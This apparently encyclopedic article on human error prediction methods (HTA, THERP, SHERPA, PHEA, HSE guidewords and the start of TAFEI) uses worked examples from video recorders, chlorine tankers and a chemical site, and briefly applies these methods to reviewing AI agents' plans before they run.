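# SHERPA, HEIST and TAFEI: predicting errors in task sequences and reviewing AI-generated plans

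## Task analysis and the study of human error before 1986

Human error identification is a branch of human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures. An analyst writes out a task step by step and predicts where a trained person could go wrong, what would follow and whether anyone would notice in time. SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), HEIST (Human Error Identification in Systems Tool) and TAFEI (Task Analysis for Error Identification) are techniques for doing this. Salmon, Stanton and Walker (2003), in *Human Factors Design Methods Review*, trace such techniques to the disasters at Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl, in which operators' errors played a part. Analysts now apply them both to systems in use and to designs that exist only on paper.

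Task analysis and the study of human error both began before all three disasters. Psychologists who trained operators for steelworks and petrochemical plants developed ways to describe a task in writing. Methods for counting errors came from engineers who wanted to know how often workers would make them while assembling nuclear weapons.

### Hierarchical task analysis

John Annett, Keith Duncan and their colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in the 1960s and set it out in full in 1971. Until then, industry had relied on time-and-motion study, which suits jobs made up of repeated movements. It is little help in analysing the work of someone who watches instruments for an hour and then makes one difficult decision. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) restates the principles of the 1971 work, chiefly that the analyst should start with goals and consider activities later.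 People reach the same goal by different routes on different days, so a list of actions alone can mislead.

A goal, for Annett, is a state of affairs that someone could check. The analyst splits it into sub-goals, splits those again, and writes a rule at each level for the order in which to pursue them. Annett calls this rule a plan; "HTA plan" is the safer name, since AI systems also write plans, of a different kind. Dix, Finlay and colleagues (1993), in *Task Analysis*, give an example small enough to show whole:

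| Number | Goal or task step | HTA plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean the house | Do 1, 2, 3 and 5 in order; do 4 whenever the dust bag fills up |
| 1 | Get out the vacuum cleaner | |
| 2 | Fit the right attachment | |
| 3 | Clean the rooms | Do any of 3.1 to 3.3, in any order, according to which rooms need it |
| 3.1 | Vacuum the hall | |
| 3.2 | Vacuum the living rooms | |
| 3.3 | Vacuum the bedrooms | |
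| 4 | Empty the dust bag | |
| 5 | Put everything away | |

The numbers identify the entries but don't give the order in which they are carried out. Emptying the bag is number 4, but it may happen halfway through the bedrooms or not at all, and only the HTA plan shows this. The entries with nothing beneath them are the task steps, the level at which an analyst later looks for errors. HTA plans also differ in what people must do to follow them. In a fixed sequence, a person only has to remember the order, while HTA plan 3 requires someone to look at the rooms and judge. Annett adds a third type, in which a person must divide attention between two goals at once.

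Each unit in the hierarchy, which Annett calls an operation, has a goal, an input that activates the goal, an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. For step 4, the input is a full bag and the feedback is an empty bag. Annett thinks analysts neglect feedback because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x", and so assume that whoever does x will succeed.

An analyst could keep splitting a task into smaller steps indefinitely. "Empty the dust bag", for example, could become "open the lid, unclip the bag, tip it out, clip it back". In 1967, Annett and Duncan proposed multiplying the probability of failure (*p*) by its cost (*c*) and stopping when the product is acceptable. A mistake in emptying the dust bag leaves some dust on the carpet, so the analysis can stop there even if people often make one. Emptying a vessel in a chemical plant might need ten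 more lines even though operators almost never get it wrong, because a mistake could be serious. Annett admits that *p* and *c* are often estimates, but the rule still gives a good HTA uneven depth. In Andrew Shepherd's analysis of a supermarket checkout, which Annett reproduces, "clean conveyor" stays a single line while "enter price" splits into five, including weighing loose goods and keying in a price by hand.

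Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) does not include a list of errors, and Annett states explicitly that the diagnostic categories must come from elsewhere. An analyst who has completed an HTA knows where in the task to look for errors, but still needs to know which kinds to look for. SHERPA's error modes, such as "operation omitted", were one attempt to provide these categories.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

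In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by what the person intended. If the intention was sound but the action did not go as planned, the error is a slip (a failure in doing) or a lapse (a failure in remembering). If the action went as planned but did not achieve its purpose, the plan was at fault and the error is a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse, and a physician who adjusts an antibiotic dose with the wrong formula makes a mistake.

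The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, which distinguishes it from an error. The HSE adds that malice is rare. Most people who break a rule want to get the job done, often with badly designed equipment or procedures.

These terms describe what went on in a person's head, but an observer sees only behaviour. According to Reason, a person who omits a step may never have planned it, may have planned it and forgotten, may have dropped it in the middle of the sequence, or may have missed the gap when checking progress. A single cause can also produce errors that look like opposites. Someone who returns to a task after a phone call will omit a step if they believe the task is further along than it is, or repeat one if they believe it is less far along.

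Analysts distinguish error modes from psychological error mechanisms. An error mode is the outward form of an error, such as "operation omitted" or "right operation on wrong object", whatever its cause. A psychological error mechanism is the mental process that produced the error, such as a failure of memory. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber distinguish what has happened from why it has happened. An analyst who has only a written task can list error modes with some confidence, but has to guess at the mechanisms, since the person doing the task may not have started work yet. The HSE concedes that even after an accident it can be hard to tell a slip from a mistake.

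The causes still matter when choosing a remedy. Training helps with mistakes, but the HSE holds that it cannot eliminate slips, which trained people make because they no longer need to concentrate. Stanton and Baber describe a classic case from the 1940s, when the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis wondered why pilots who had just landed so often retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The designer had put identical toggle switches for the two controls side by side. Chapanis proposed separating the switches and giving each a distinct shape or marking, or disabling the gear switch once the aircraft was down.

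The most influential account of the mental side before 1986 came from Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, in his 1983 paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*. He distinguished three levels of performance. At the skill level, people act smoothly and without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle, and cannot explain how they do it. At the rule level, they recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule or a written procedure, which they can usually report. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so they have to state the goal to themselves, reason from a mental model of how the system works, and test possible actions in their heads or by trial and error. Reason's categories correspond to these levels. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level, the wrong antibiotic formula is a rule-based mistake, and a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need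 a different dose makes a knowledge-based one. Rasmussen warned that the levels interact, so a single task can draw on all three.

### THERP and the accident at Three Mile Island

Reliability engineers already had failure rates for pumps and valves and wanted the same for people. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, dates the first formal method to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories spent the 1960s collecting data, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons, and by 1975 he had applied the method to nuclear power stations. He and H. E. Guttmann then wrote a THERP handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983.

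Swain and Guttmann distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to perform a step, from errors of commission, in which the person performs it incorrectly. They list three kinds of commission error separately because their causes often differ: extraneous acts, steps performed out of sequence, and steps performed too early or too late. Behaviour counts as an error only if it could harm the system, so an extraneous act such as scratching one's nose does not count.

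The analyst then assigns each error a probability, ideally the number of times people made it divided by the number of times they could have. The draft handbook gives these probabilities in the form .01 (.002 to .02), meaning a best estimate of one in a hundred and about a 10% chance that the true figure lies outside the range. Much of the mathematics deals with dependence between steps. Suppose a technician calibrates two gauges, with a basic error probability of .05 on each. If the two steps are independent, the chance of getting both wrong is .05 × .05, or .0025. If an error on the first guarantees an error on the second, the chance is .05, twenty times higher. An analyst who assumes independence for convenience can therefore make a pair of safeguards look far more reliable than it is.

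Several of THERP's ideas remained in use longer than its error probabilities. One is performance shaping factors, the conditions, such as stress or a poor control layout, that make errors more or less likely. Another is the distinction between an error and its consequence. In Swain and Guttmann's example, an operator spills coffee, and it lands on the floor instead of the control panel. The error is the same in either case, and only luck made it harmless. They also distinguish errors that someone or something in the system corrects from errors that lead to a bad outcome.

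THERP dealt less well with operators who performed every step competently but had misunderstood the situation. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a meltdown, and Rasmussen quotes what two of its operators later told Congress. Frederick had taken a high gauge reading to mean that there was too much water in the system. He interpreted the reading using the emergency procedure, which was written for the accidents the designers expected. Faust described the crew as still "trying to determine which procedure to go by", although no procedure covered the event. In Rasmussen's terms, the operators were looking for a rule in a situation that called for knowledge, an error that is poorly described as omitting a step or using the wrong switch.

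A study for the NRC's special inquiry into the accident examined how far the control room's design, the training and the emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors. According to another NRC document, analyses after the accident showed that too little consideration had been given to people's capabilities and limitations.

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) later objected in *INTENT* that THERP leaves out errors of intention, where the fault lies "more in the thinking than in the doing". Its errors of commission cover selection and execution, such as picking the wrong control from a row or misreading a display. When Gertman and colleagues searched a large data bank of nuclear failure rates for errors of intention, they found none. They listed twenty of their own, including one in which a crew faces several faults at once and solves the minor one.

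The criticism can go too far. Boring agrees that THERP heavily emphasized omissions, but points out that the handbook does discuss cognition and errors of commission, and that the NRC relied on a refined THERP more after the accident than before it. Swain and Guttmann noted the lack of models for the reliability of thinking. The handbook's coverage was incomplete, and the gap closed slowly. *Context and human reliability analysis* (Dougherty, 1993) still listed errors of diagnosis and decision as unfinished work.

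### Whether prediction is possible at all

Three Mile Island also supports an old objection to error prediction. If anything that can go wrong will go wrong, a complete list of possible errors would be endless, and the accident that matters will be one that nobody listed.

Stanton and Baber reply that the analyst knows the task and the device, which together restrict what a person can plausibly do. A vending machine with one coin slot and a keypad, for example, limits the ways a person can fail to buy chocolate. They also aim to predict only the most likely or most annoying errors, rather than every possible one. They have some evidence that the list of error types is short. In an earlier study of more than 300 interactions between people and a machine, 90% of the error types had appeared within the first 20 interactions, and no new type appeared after the 75th.

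Reason gives a psychological argument for the same conclusion. He writes that errors take "recurrent and predictable forms" because people who are short of attention or information fall back on what is frequent and familiar. About 40% of absent-minded slips occur when a strong habit intrudes. In 1982 a Welsh bus driver drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route where he normally drove a single-decker, and six people died. An analyst who knew the route and the driver's routine could have predicted this error, though not the day it would happen.

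This answers the objection for routine tasks on familiar equipment. It is a weaker answer for Frederick and Faust, because it depends on knowing the task, and the designers at Three Mile Island had not foreseen the task the operators faced. A technique that works from a written task description will miss whatever the writer of that description did not foresee.

### The AI-generated plan

An AI-generated plan is a sequence of steps that an AI system proposes and someone reviews before it runs. The system is often an AI agent, which carries out the steps itself, usually by calling software tools. For example, an agent asked to move a company's customer records to a new server might propose to back up the old database, copy the records, compare the two record counts, switch the website to the new server and, if the counts match, delete the old database.

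The AI-generated plan is laid out like an HTA, with an overall goal and five task steps under it. An HTA plan governs the order of the steps, which is a fixed sequence with a condition attached to the deletion, and the comparison of record counts is feedback in Annett's sense. Annett remarks that the concept of an operation applies equally to a human or a machine operator, though he was writing about how designers divide work between the two. The person who has to approve the plan has roughly what an analyst has after finishing a task analysis, and the same reason to look for problems before the last step deletes anything. Analysts spent decades developing error lists and table columns for that job, but they had human operators in mind, and AI agents may or may not fail in similar ways.

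## SHERPA and its table of errors, 1986 to 1994

David Embrey, of the consultancy Human Reliability Associates, presented SHERPA in 1986 at a conference on nuclear power in Knoxville, Tennessee. He designed it for the process industries, which Salmon and colleagues take to include power stations, petrochemical plants, and oil and gas extraction. The analyst takes the task steps at the bottom of an HTA one at a time, compares each with a short list of error modes, and fills in a row of a table for every error that seems possible. Other analysts later used the same table on ticket machines, vending machines and car radios. (Di Pasquale and colleagues later gave the same acronym to a simulator, which is a different method.)

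Chemical companies already had a similar method for their equipment, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which ICI developed in the late 1960s. A team goes through a process with guidewords such as "more than" or "later than" and works out what each deviation would do. Embrey (1992), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Prediction of Human Error in Safety Assessments*, objected that a HAZOP gives no explicit guidance on human causes. A team that thinks only of hardware failures may dismiss an event as too unlikely to consider, even though a person could easily cause it. SHERPA provides guidewords for the errors a person could make.

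The first version of SHERPA also required the analyst to name the psychological mechanism behind each error. Later versions dropped this step, and Salmon and colleagues list as a disadvantage that SHERPA does not explain the thinking behind errors.

### The eight steps

SHERPA has eight steps, the first of which is the HTA. Embrey's test for how far to split a task is simpler than Annett and Duncan's, which multiplies probability by cost. At each level, the analyst asks whether an error there could have serious consequences, and stops splitting if the answer is definitely no.

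Next, the analyst classifies each task step as one of five types:

- action, such as pressing a button or opening a door
- checking, such as carrying out a procedural check
- retrieval, such as getting information from a screen or a manual
- communication, such as talking to another party
- selection, such as choosing one alternative over another

The type determines which error modes the analyst considers in the third step. Salmon and colleagues give 24 error modes. The invented examples in the table below all concern someone baking a loaf of bread.

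| Code | Error mode | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Operation too long/short | Knead the dough for two minutes instead of ten |
| A2 | Operation mistimed | Put the loaf in before the oven is hot |
| A3 | Operation in wrong direction | Turn the oven dial down instead of up |
| A4 | Operation too little/much | Add three spoons of salt instead of one |
| A5 | Misalign | Leave the tin hanging over the edge of the shelf |
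| A6 | Right operation on wrong object | Switch on the hob instead of the oven |
| A7 | Wrong operation on right object | Whisk the dough instead of kneading it |
| A8 | Operation omitted | Leave out the yeast |
| A9 | Operation incomplete | Grease half of the tin |
| A10 | Wrong operation on wrong object | Whisk the eggs when the dough needs kneading |
| C1 | Check omitted | Never look to see whether the loaf is done |
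| C2 | Check incomplete | Look at the top of the loaf but not underneath |
| C3 | Right check on wrong object | Tap the loaf that went in last, not the one due out |
| C4 | Wrong check on right object | Judge by colour when the recipe says to tap |
| C5 | Check mistimed | Look after the crust has burnt |
| C6 | Wrong check on wrong object | Look at the colour of the rolls when the loaf needs tapping |
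| R1 | Information not obtained | Never read the baking temperature |
| R2 | Wrong information obtained | Read the temperature for rolls |
| R3 | Information retrieval incomplete | Read the temperature but not the time |
| I1 | Information not communicated | Go out without telling anyone the loaf is in the oven |
| I2 | Wrong information communicated | Tell a flatmate to take it out at four instead of three |
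| I3 | Information communication incomplete | Tell a flatmate to take it out, but not when |
| S1 | Selection omitted | Start without choosing an oven setting |
| S2 | Wrong selection made | Choose the grill setting |

The analyst enters an error in the table only if it is credible, meaning that someone who knows the task judges it possible. The analyst then describes the form it would take on the equipment being studied, because the code "A6" alone is no use to a designer. A description such as "switches on the hob instead of the oven" might lead a designer to move a knob.

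In the fourth step, the analyst writes down the consequence of the error in full, because the later ratings depend on it. Embrey distinguishes three outcomes. The task may fail to achieve its objective, it may fail and also cause other harm, or it may succeed but cause harm elsewhere. He thinks risk assessors have concentrated on the first and neglected the other two. As an example of the second, he describes an operator who sees the pressure rise in a reactor, assumes an output line is blocked and starts clearing it. If the real cause is impurities that have started a reaction that gives off heat, the operator has carried out the wrong task and omitted the one that was needed. For the third, he imagines someone connecting pipework in a way that works for the present task but causes an accident when another process starts up through the same pipes.

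Recovery comes fifth. The analyst enters the number of a later task step at which the person could correct the error, or "None" if there is no such step.

In an example from Embrey, one missing entry in the error list or the recovery column changes the estimated frequency of an accident about tenfold. A road tanker fills a storage tank with flammable liquid, and a conventional analysis puts the frequency of a major release at 0.032 a year, or about one in thirty years. Adding an error the analysis might have missed, a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone accidentally opens a similar-looking valve, raises the frequency to about one release every three years. If that error is left out but the operator can see liquid escaping and fails to shut the tanker's valve only one time in ten, the frequency falls to about one in three hundred years.

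In the sixth step the analyst rates the probability of the error as low, medium or high:

- low (L) if nobody has ever known the error to occur
- medium (M) if it has occurred on previous occasions
- high (H) if it occurs frequently

These ratings are not meant to be as precise as THERP's decimals, and they rest on past records or an expert's memory. That is a weakness when a design exists only on paper, because no errors have occurred yet and a strict reading of the rule would rate every error as low probability. The analyst has to rely on experience with similar equipment instead.

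The seventh step in SHERPA is a yes-or-no judgement of criticality. The analyst marks an error critical if it would lead to a serious incident, and has to define "serious" before starting. In industry, "serious" usually means substantial damage to plant or product, or injury to people.

Finally, the analyst looks for remedies that would have prevented the error or reduced its consequences, grouping them under equipment, training, procedures and organisation. Since some remedies are expensive, the analyst then considers how well each one would prevent incidents, whether it justifies its cost, whether users would accept it and whether it is practicable.

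All this needs only pen and paper, though a spreadsheet makes it less tedious. Salmon and colleagues cite a study in which beginners learned SHERPA in about three hours, or twice that if they also had to learn HTA. They then took an average of two hours and forty minutes to analyse a car radio-cassette player.

### The video recorder

The example that Salmon and colleagues reproduce is Baber and Stanton's 1996 analysis of setting a videocassette recorder (VCR) to record a television programme. The HTA has 17 task steps at its lowest level. The user switches the machine on, checks its clock, inserts a cassette, pulls down a front cover, and then works through the buttons for channel, day, start time and finish time. These are seven of the 21 errors in the table, slightly reworded:

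| Task step | Mode | Error | Consequence | Recovery | P | Critical | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Switch VCR on | A8 | Fails to switch it on | Cannot proceed | Immediate | L | | Let any button switch it on |
| 1.2 Check clock | C1 | Omits the check | Clock may be wrong | None | L | ! | Set the clock automatically by radio |
| 1.3 Insert cassette | A3 | Inserts it the wrong way round | Damage to VCR | Immediate | L | ! | Strengthen the mechanism |
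| 1.3 Insert cassette | A8 | Fails to insert it | Cannot record | Task 3 | L | | Prompt on the screen |
| 4.1.1 Press "channel up" | A8 | Fails to press it | Wrong channel | None | M | ! | Enter the channel number on a keypad |
| 4.3 Set start time | I2 | Enters the wrong time | Wrong programme recorded | None | L | ! | Set the time on an analogue clock face |
| 4.4 Wait five seconds | A1 | Fails to wait | Start time not set | Task 4.5 | L | | Remove the need to wait |

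A user who forgets to switch the machine on notices at once, because nothing works. Baber and Stanton enter "Immediate" for this error, meaning that it becomes apparent at the step where it occurs. They rate it low and not critical, and it hardly needs a remedy.

A user who forgets the cassette gets one or two steps further before noticing the error, since the entry under recovery is task 3, where the user prepares the machine for programming. An on-screen prompt would reveal the error sooner.

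The recovery entry for the wrong start time is "None", which means that no later step in the task lets the user correct the error before its consequence occurs. The user types 8.00 instead of 9.00, the recorder accepts it, and none of the remaining steps involves looking at the start time again. The user will discover the error only on sitting down to watch the film, after the broadcast has ended.

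Inserting the cassette backwards is a critical error even though its recovery is "Immediate", because the mechanism may have broken by the time the user notices the resistance. A reader who only looks for "None" in the recovery column would miss this exception. Eleven of the 21 errors have "None" under recovery, and Baber and Stanton mark all eleven critical. Missing a television programme is enough to make an error critical here, because the goal of the task is to record the right one.

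Twelve of the 21 errors are omissions (A8), partly because the machine has so many separate buttons that a user can forget to press. Omissions may also come to mind more easily, since any step can be left out, while predicting an error such as A5 takes some thought about the equipment.

#### Classifying a step

The start time has the code I2, "wrong information communicated". The definition of communication refers to talking to another party, which here is a video recorder. The choice is defensible because the user is telling the machine something, but another analyst would classify the button presses as an action. The choice affects the analysis because communication has three error modes and action has ten. An analyst who chose action would have considered whether the user might hold the button down too long and overshoot (A4), or set the finish time by mistake (A6).

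Embrey classified a similar error in a third way in his 1992 analysis of a chlorine tanker. In one step, an operator enters a target weight into a weighing system, which is much like entering a start time into a recorder. Embrey coded a wrong weight as R2, "wrong information obtained", which is a retrieval error, presumably because he thought the operator would most likely enter a wrong number after reading a wrong one. So two expert analyses put nearly the same step under different error types, and neither used the type a beginner would probably pick.

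In both cases, the table still included the error, a wrong number in the machine. A poor classification is harmful because it hides errors that belong to the other types. An analyst who is unsure of the type can go through two lists instead of one, which takes a few more minutes.

#### Remedies that keep the task

Every remedy in the video-recorder table is a change to the machine, which makes sense for a product that people take home without any training. Several are good, and the best remove a step, such as the five-second wait. But Salmon and colleagues point out that the analysis limits the improvements. The analyst starts from the steps of the present task and repairs them one at a time, so the method won't lead a designer to a recorder that needs no programming. They also warn that some of the errors and remedies SHERPA produces are unlikely or not believable, and time spent on those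 is wasted.

### Predictive Human Error Analysis

Embrey continued to develop the method under the name Predictive Human Error Analysis (PHEA). In 1992 he made it part of a larger procedure, the System for Predictive Error Analysis and Reduction (SPEAR), which begins with choosing the hazardous tasks in a plant and ends with feeding the results into a full risk assessment. Embrey, Kontogiannis and Green described PHEA for American industry in *Guidelines for Preventing Human Error in Process Safety* (1994), a book for the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

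PHEA has no probability column. The analyst judges likelihood from performance shaping factors, which Embrey prefers to call performance influencing factors because they don't determine the outcome by themselves. They act on tendencies people already have, such as a limited memory. In the tanker example, he rates four of them on a scale from 1 to 9: time stress 7, distractions 7, operators' experience and training 8, and procedures 5. High stress and frequent distractions make errors more likely, good training makes them less likely, and the procedures are about average for the industry.

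These ratings also help to decide which tasks to analyse in detail. Embrey combines them with the seriousness of an error and the frequency of the task. When the consequences are serious and conditions are good, he continues to a detailed analysis if people do the task often and stops if it is rare. He considers frequency because a company that loads tankers 5,000 times a year across its sites should expect even an error with a probability of one in ten thousand once every two years.

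#### Errors in the HTA plan

SHERPA's 24 modes all concern single steps. They leave out the person who carries out every step correctly but should have been doing something else. The 1994 guidelines address this by separating three analyses:

- Preconditioned plan analysis looks for errors in planning the task, or in making sure that the right conditions hold before it begins.
- Embedded plan analysis covers errors in following the HTA plan, such as ignoring a condition that governs the steps.
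- Task element analysis is the step-by-step search for error modes, as in SHERPA.

The house-cleaning example includes one error of each kind. Vacuuming before anyone has picked the toys up off the floor violates a precondition. Continuing with a full dust bag departs from the HTA plan, which says to empty the bag whenever it fills. Fitting the wrong attachment is an error at a single step.

The guidelines' error list has the same 24 step-level modes as SHERPA, with communication renamed "transmission", and adds two plan errors: "plan preconditions ignored" (P1) and "incorrect plan executed" (P2). Embrey's 1992 list made finer distinctions, with four plan errors: executing an incorrect plan, a correct plan that did not suit the situation, a correct plan too soon or too late, or a correct plan in the wrong order. He traced the first to out-of-date procedures or inadequate training, and the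 second to misdiagnosis or unclear conditions for starting a procedure. The Three Mile Island crew's error fits the second type well. The 1994 codes would class it as "incorrect plan executed", which suggests that the procedure was faulty rather than that it did not apply.

Plan errors make more work than step errors because, as Embrey explains, the analyst has to follow up both the task that people did not do and the one they did instead, which may be more dangerous.

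He also insists on analysing the higher levels of the HTA as well as the lowest. In the tanker task, "prepare tanker for filling" consists of five operations. An analyst who examined only the valve movements would not think to record that someone might skip the preparation entirely, do the last three operations in the wrong order, or check the wrong tanker to see whether it is empty.

#### The chlorine tanker

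Embrey publishes a small part of the results for the tanker. The error modes use SHERPA's wording, except that he calls actions "operations".

| Task step | Error mode | Error | Recovery | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Verify tanker is empty | Check omitted | Nobody verifies it | None | Chlorine escapes when the valve opens |
| 2.3 Enter target weight | Wrong information obtained | Operator enters the wrong weight | On check | Alarm does not sound before the tanker overfills |
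| 3.2.2 Check tanker while filling | Check omitted | Nobody monitors the filling | On initial weight alarm | Alarm alerts the operator if correctly set; leaks found late |
| 3.2.3 Attend tanker for last 2–3 tonnes | Operation omitted | Operator fails to attend | At step 3.2.5 | Tanker overfills if nobody notices the alarm within ten minutes |
| 3.2.5 Cancel final weight alarm | Operation omitted | Operator takes the final alarm for the initial one | None | Tanker overfills |

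The last row shows an effect of dropping the psychological mechanism. The operator omits a step after confusing two alarms that sound alike, so Embrey recommends completely different tones for them. An analyst could not derive this remedy from the error mode alone. The mode is "operation omitted", which suggests a reminder, but the operator has not forgotten anything. Embrey could find the right remedy because the error description explains why the step goes wrong. Without a separate column for the cause, the table includes it only if the analyst thinks to put it in the description.

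The rows are also less independent than they look. If nobody monitors the filling, the listed recovery is the initial weight alarm, "if correctly set". An operator who entered the wrong weight at step 2.3 has not set it correctly. Each error has a recovery when taken alone, but entering the wrong weight removes the recovery for failing to monitor, and no row covers the two errors together. THERP tries to allow for this kind of dependence between steps.

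For every row, Embrey suggests remedies under the headings of procedures, training and equipment. To stop operators entering the wrong target weight, for instance, he proposes that a second person validate the figure, that trainers teach operators to double-check what they enter, and that the system set the alarm automatically from the tanker's unladen weight. Setting the alarm automatically removes the typing and most of the opportunity for error.

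The 1994 guidelines use a similar table. In their example, an operator adjusts a controller in a chemical process. If the operator changes the wrong controller, the plant may run at the wrong setting, but the readings change noticeably at the next step, which gives the operator a chance to recover. The guidelines recommend PHEA for critical systems, where it is worth trying to find every credible error, and cite a 1987 study of a calibration task in support of the method. They also note that the analysis takes substantial time when a task has many steps, and that it succeeds only if the analyst knows the task in detail.

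### The Health and Safety Executive's guidewords

The HSE's inspectors use its human factors toolkit on site visits, in accident investigations and when assessing companies' safety reports. Companies use it too. One of its core topics is "Identifying human failures". HSE's *Human factors in risk assessment* recommends the approach in that topic as a useful and effective qualitative framework, and advises that most industries don't need to calculate probabilities as well.

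The toolkit's guidewords appear in CIA's *Raising Awareness of Human Factors* (2019), a guide from Britain's Chemical Industries Association. They clearly belong to the same family as Embrey's lists:

| List | Action | Checking | Retrieval | Communication | Selection | Planning | Violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEA, 1992 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| PHEA, 1994 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 26 |
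| SHERPA, 2003 review | 10 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| HSE guidewords | 11 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 29 |

The HSE list leaves out "wrong operation on wrong object" and "wrong check on wrong object", as Embrey did in 1992. This loses little, because an analyst who has considered the wrong operation and the wrong object separately will rarely learn much from combining them. Two of the additions, "operation too fast / too slow" and "operation too early / late", refine the timing errors. The second is hard to distinguish from "operation mistimed", which is still on the list.

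"Information incorrectly interpreted" (R4) is a more useful addition. SHERPA's three retrieval errors are getting no information, getting the wrong information and getting only part of it. R4 covers Frederick's misinterpretation of the gauge at Three Mile Island, which fits none of those three. The corresponding communication error, "information communication unclear" (I4), covers a message that is complete and correct but that the listener may not understand.

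The HSE's list does include two planning errors, "plan omitted" (P1) and "plan incorrect" (P2). P1 covers having no plan, which the 1994 guidelines have no code for, but the HSE dropped their code for ignoring the preconditions of a good plan. Neither pair of codes helps the analyst much in working out how a plan might be wrong. Barry Kirwan's later toolkit, HERA, has more detailed questions about goals and plans.

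The last code, V1 ("deliberate actions"), has no equivalent in SHERPA or PHEA. From outside, a violation looks like any other error, because an operator who skips a check on purpose and one who forgets it have both omitted a check. But the two need different entries in the rest of the row. An operator who forgot the check may notice later and go back, while one who skipped it to save time has no reason to. Training and reminders might help the first operator but not the second, who already knows the rule. A single code covers a large subject thinly, but it does make the analyst consider whether anyone would be tempted to skip the step.

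CIA also passes on a warning that a remedy at one task step can create a new critical task elsewhere. Suppose a company worries that an operator will overfill a tank, so it fits a high-level alarm and an automatic trip that stops the pump. The operator's vigilance now matters less, and the work of the technician who tests the trip matters more. The table that listed the remedy has no row for the technician's work, so the company should carry out the same kind of error analysis on the testing and maintenance.

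### SHERPA in use

SHERPA is still in use, and Embrey's firm, Human Reliability, now promotes it to makers of medical devices. The firm's *Predicting and Preventing Human Error* cites an analysis of a hospital chemotherapy department that identified 109 potential errors. Although the firm sells this kind of analysis, it advises device makers always to test their designs with users as well, because SHERPA predicts errors without observing any.

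Brunold and Mattock give a fuller account of the work in *Development of a Task Analysis Programme Addressing Safety Critical Tasks*. They describe how INEOS ChlorVinyls adopted SHERPA in 2011, under the name "Human Hazop", at its chemical site in Runcorn, north-west England, which makes chlorine and materials for PVC. The site had long relied on engineered protection. Its reviews treated human error as a given and looked for hardware to guard against it, not for ways to make it less likely.

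The company struggled to decide where to begin. The old rules classed a whole procedure as critical if it contained one critical step, so on the more hazardous plants a large share of the procedures were critical and nobody could tell which steps mattered. An earlier attempt to list and rate every task had failed when the list reached the hundreds. Teams of operators and engineers instead brainstormed the tasks in which an error could kill someone or do comparable harm. For each task, they then asked whether engineered protection would stop the accident, whether an independent procedure would, and whether someone could detect the problem and recover in time. A task got the highest priority if all three answers were no.

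Two entries in their results involve the same error, an operator who does not respond to an alarm while transferring vinyl chloride, the flammable raw material of PVC. In one transfer the receiving tank could overfill but not burst, so the team gave the consequence the lowest category. In the other the tank could fail and cause a major fire. The team put that consequence in a serious category but still gave the task a low priority, because an automatic trip would stop the pump and an operator stood by the tank with an emergency stop. Both errors would have the same SHERPA mode, and they differ only in consequence and protection.

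The exercise left about 70 tasks for detailed analysis, and each would take the full team a day, plus preparation. Brunold and Mattock call the SHERPA stage "somewhat painstaking" but say that its rigour made them highly confident that they had found the problems. They insist that someone who does the job must help write or correct the task description, and that the team must walk through the task on the plant before finishing the analysis. They stopped converting existing step-by-step instructions into HTAs because doing so added so little.

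Some of the most valuable results came before anyone filled in a SHERPA table. When operators and engineers met in person and realised that a task was critical, they often saw immediately how to avoid the task or make it safer with a simple interlock or a blank flange on a drain point.

SHERPA worked less well in the control room. Responding to an alarm takes only a few steps, and the team found SHERPA inefficient for analysing them, so it used a questionnaire on alarm response instead. The only physical step may be pressing a button. Most of the difficulty lies in working out what the alarm means and what state the plant is in, and a list of steps shows little of this reasoning.

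## TAFEI and errors found from the states of a device, from 1991

A list of steps describes the operator's actions but not the plant, which is partly why SHERPA was little help with alarms at Runcorn. Chris Baber and Neville Stanton criticized studies of much simpler machines for the same omission. In 1991 they presented Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI), in which the analyst describes the device and the user with equal care.

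Baber and Stanton, in *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, complain that many models of people using products treat the product as "a neutral object of user action". The same button may start a recording, change the channel or do nothing, depending on what the user did before. An analyst using SHERPA may allow for this, but the procedure does not require it. With TAFEI, the analyst lists the states the device can be in and, for each one, the states the user could move it to next. An error is a move that the device allows but that does not serve the user's goal.

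### From task analysis to matrix

The analysis begins with an HTA for a single goal, such as boiling a kettle. For a product with many functions, Baber and Stanton advise choosing two to five goals that represent typical use.

The analyst next draws a state-space diagram, a row of boxes showing the states the device passes through on the way to the goal. In each box the analyst lists what the device is "waiting for". A cash machine that has just accepted a card is waiting for a PIN. Once it has the PIN, it is waiting for the user to choose cash, a balance or some other service. The analyst can work out the states from the manual or, better, ask the designers.

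The analyst then draws arrows between the boxes and labels each one with the number of the HTA action that causes the move, or with M if the machine makes the move by itself. The two descriptions rarely fit at first, and Baber and Stanton report in a longer paper, also called *Task Analysis for Error Identification*, that they often have to modify both.

The last stage is a matrix with every state listed down the side and again along the top, so that each cell stands for a move from one state to another. The analyst fills in each cell by the same rule:

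- If the device cannot make the move, enter a dash.
- If it can, and the move takes the user towards the goal, enter L for legal.
- If it can, but the move does not take the user towards the goal, enter I for illegal.

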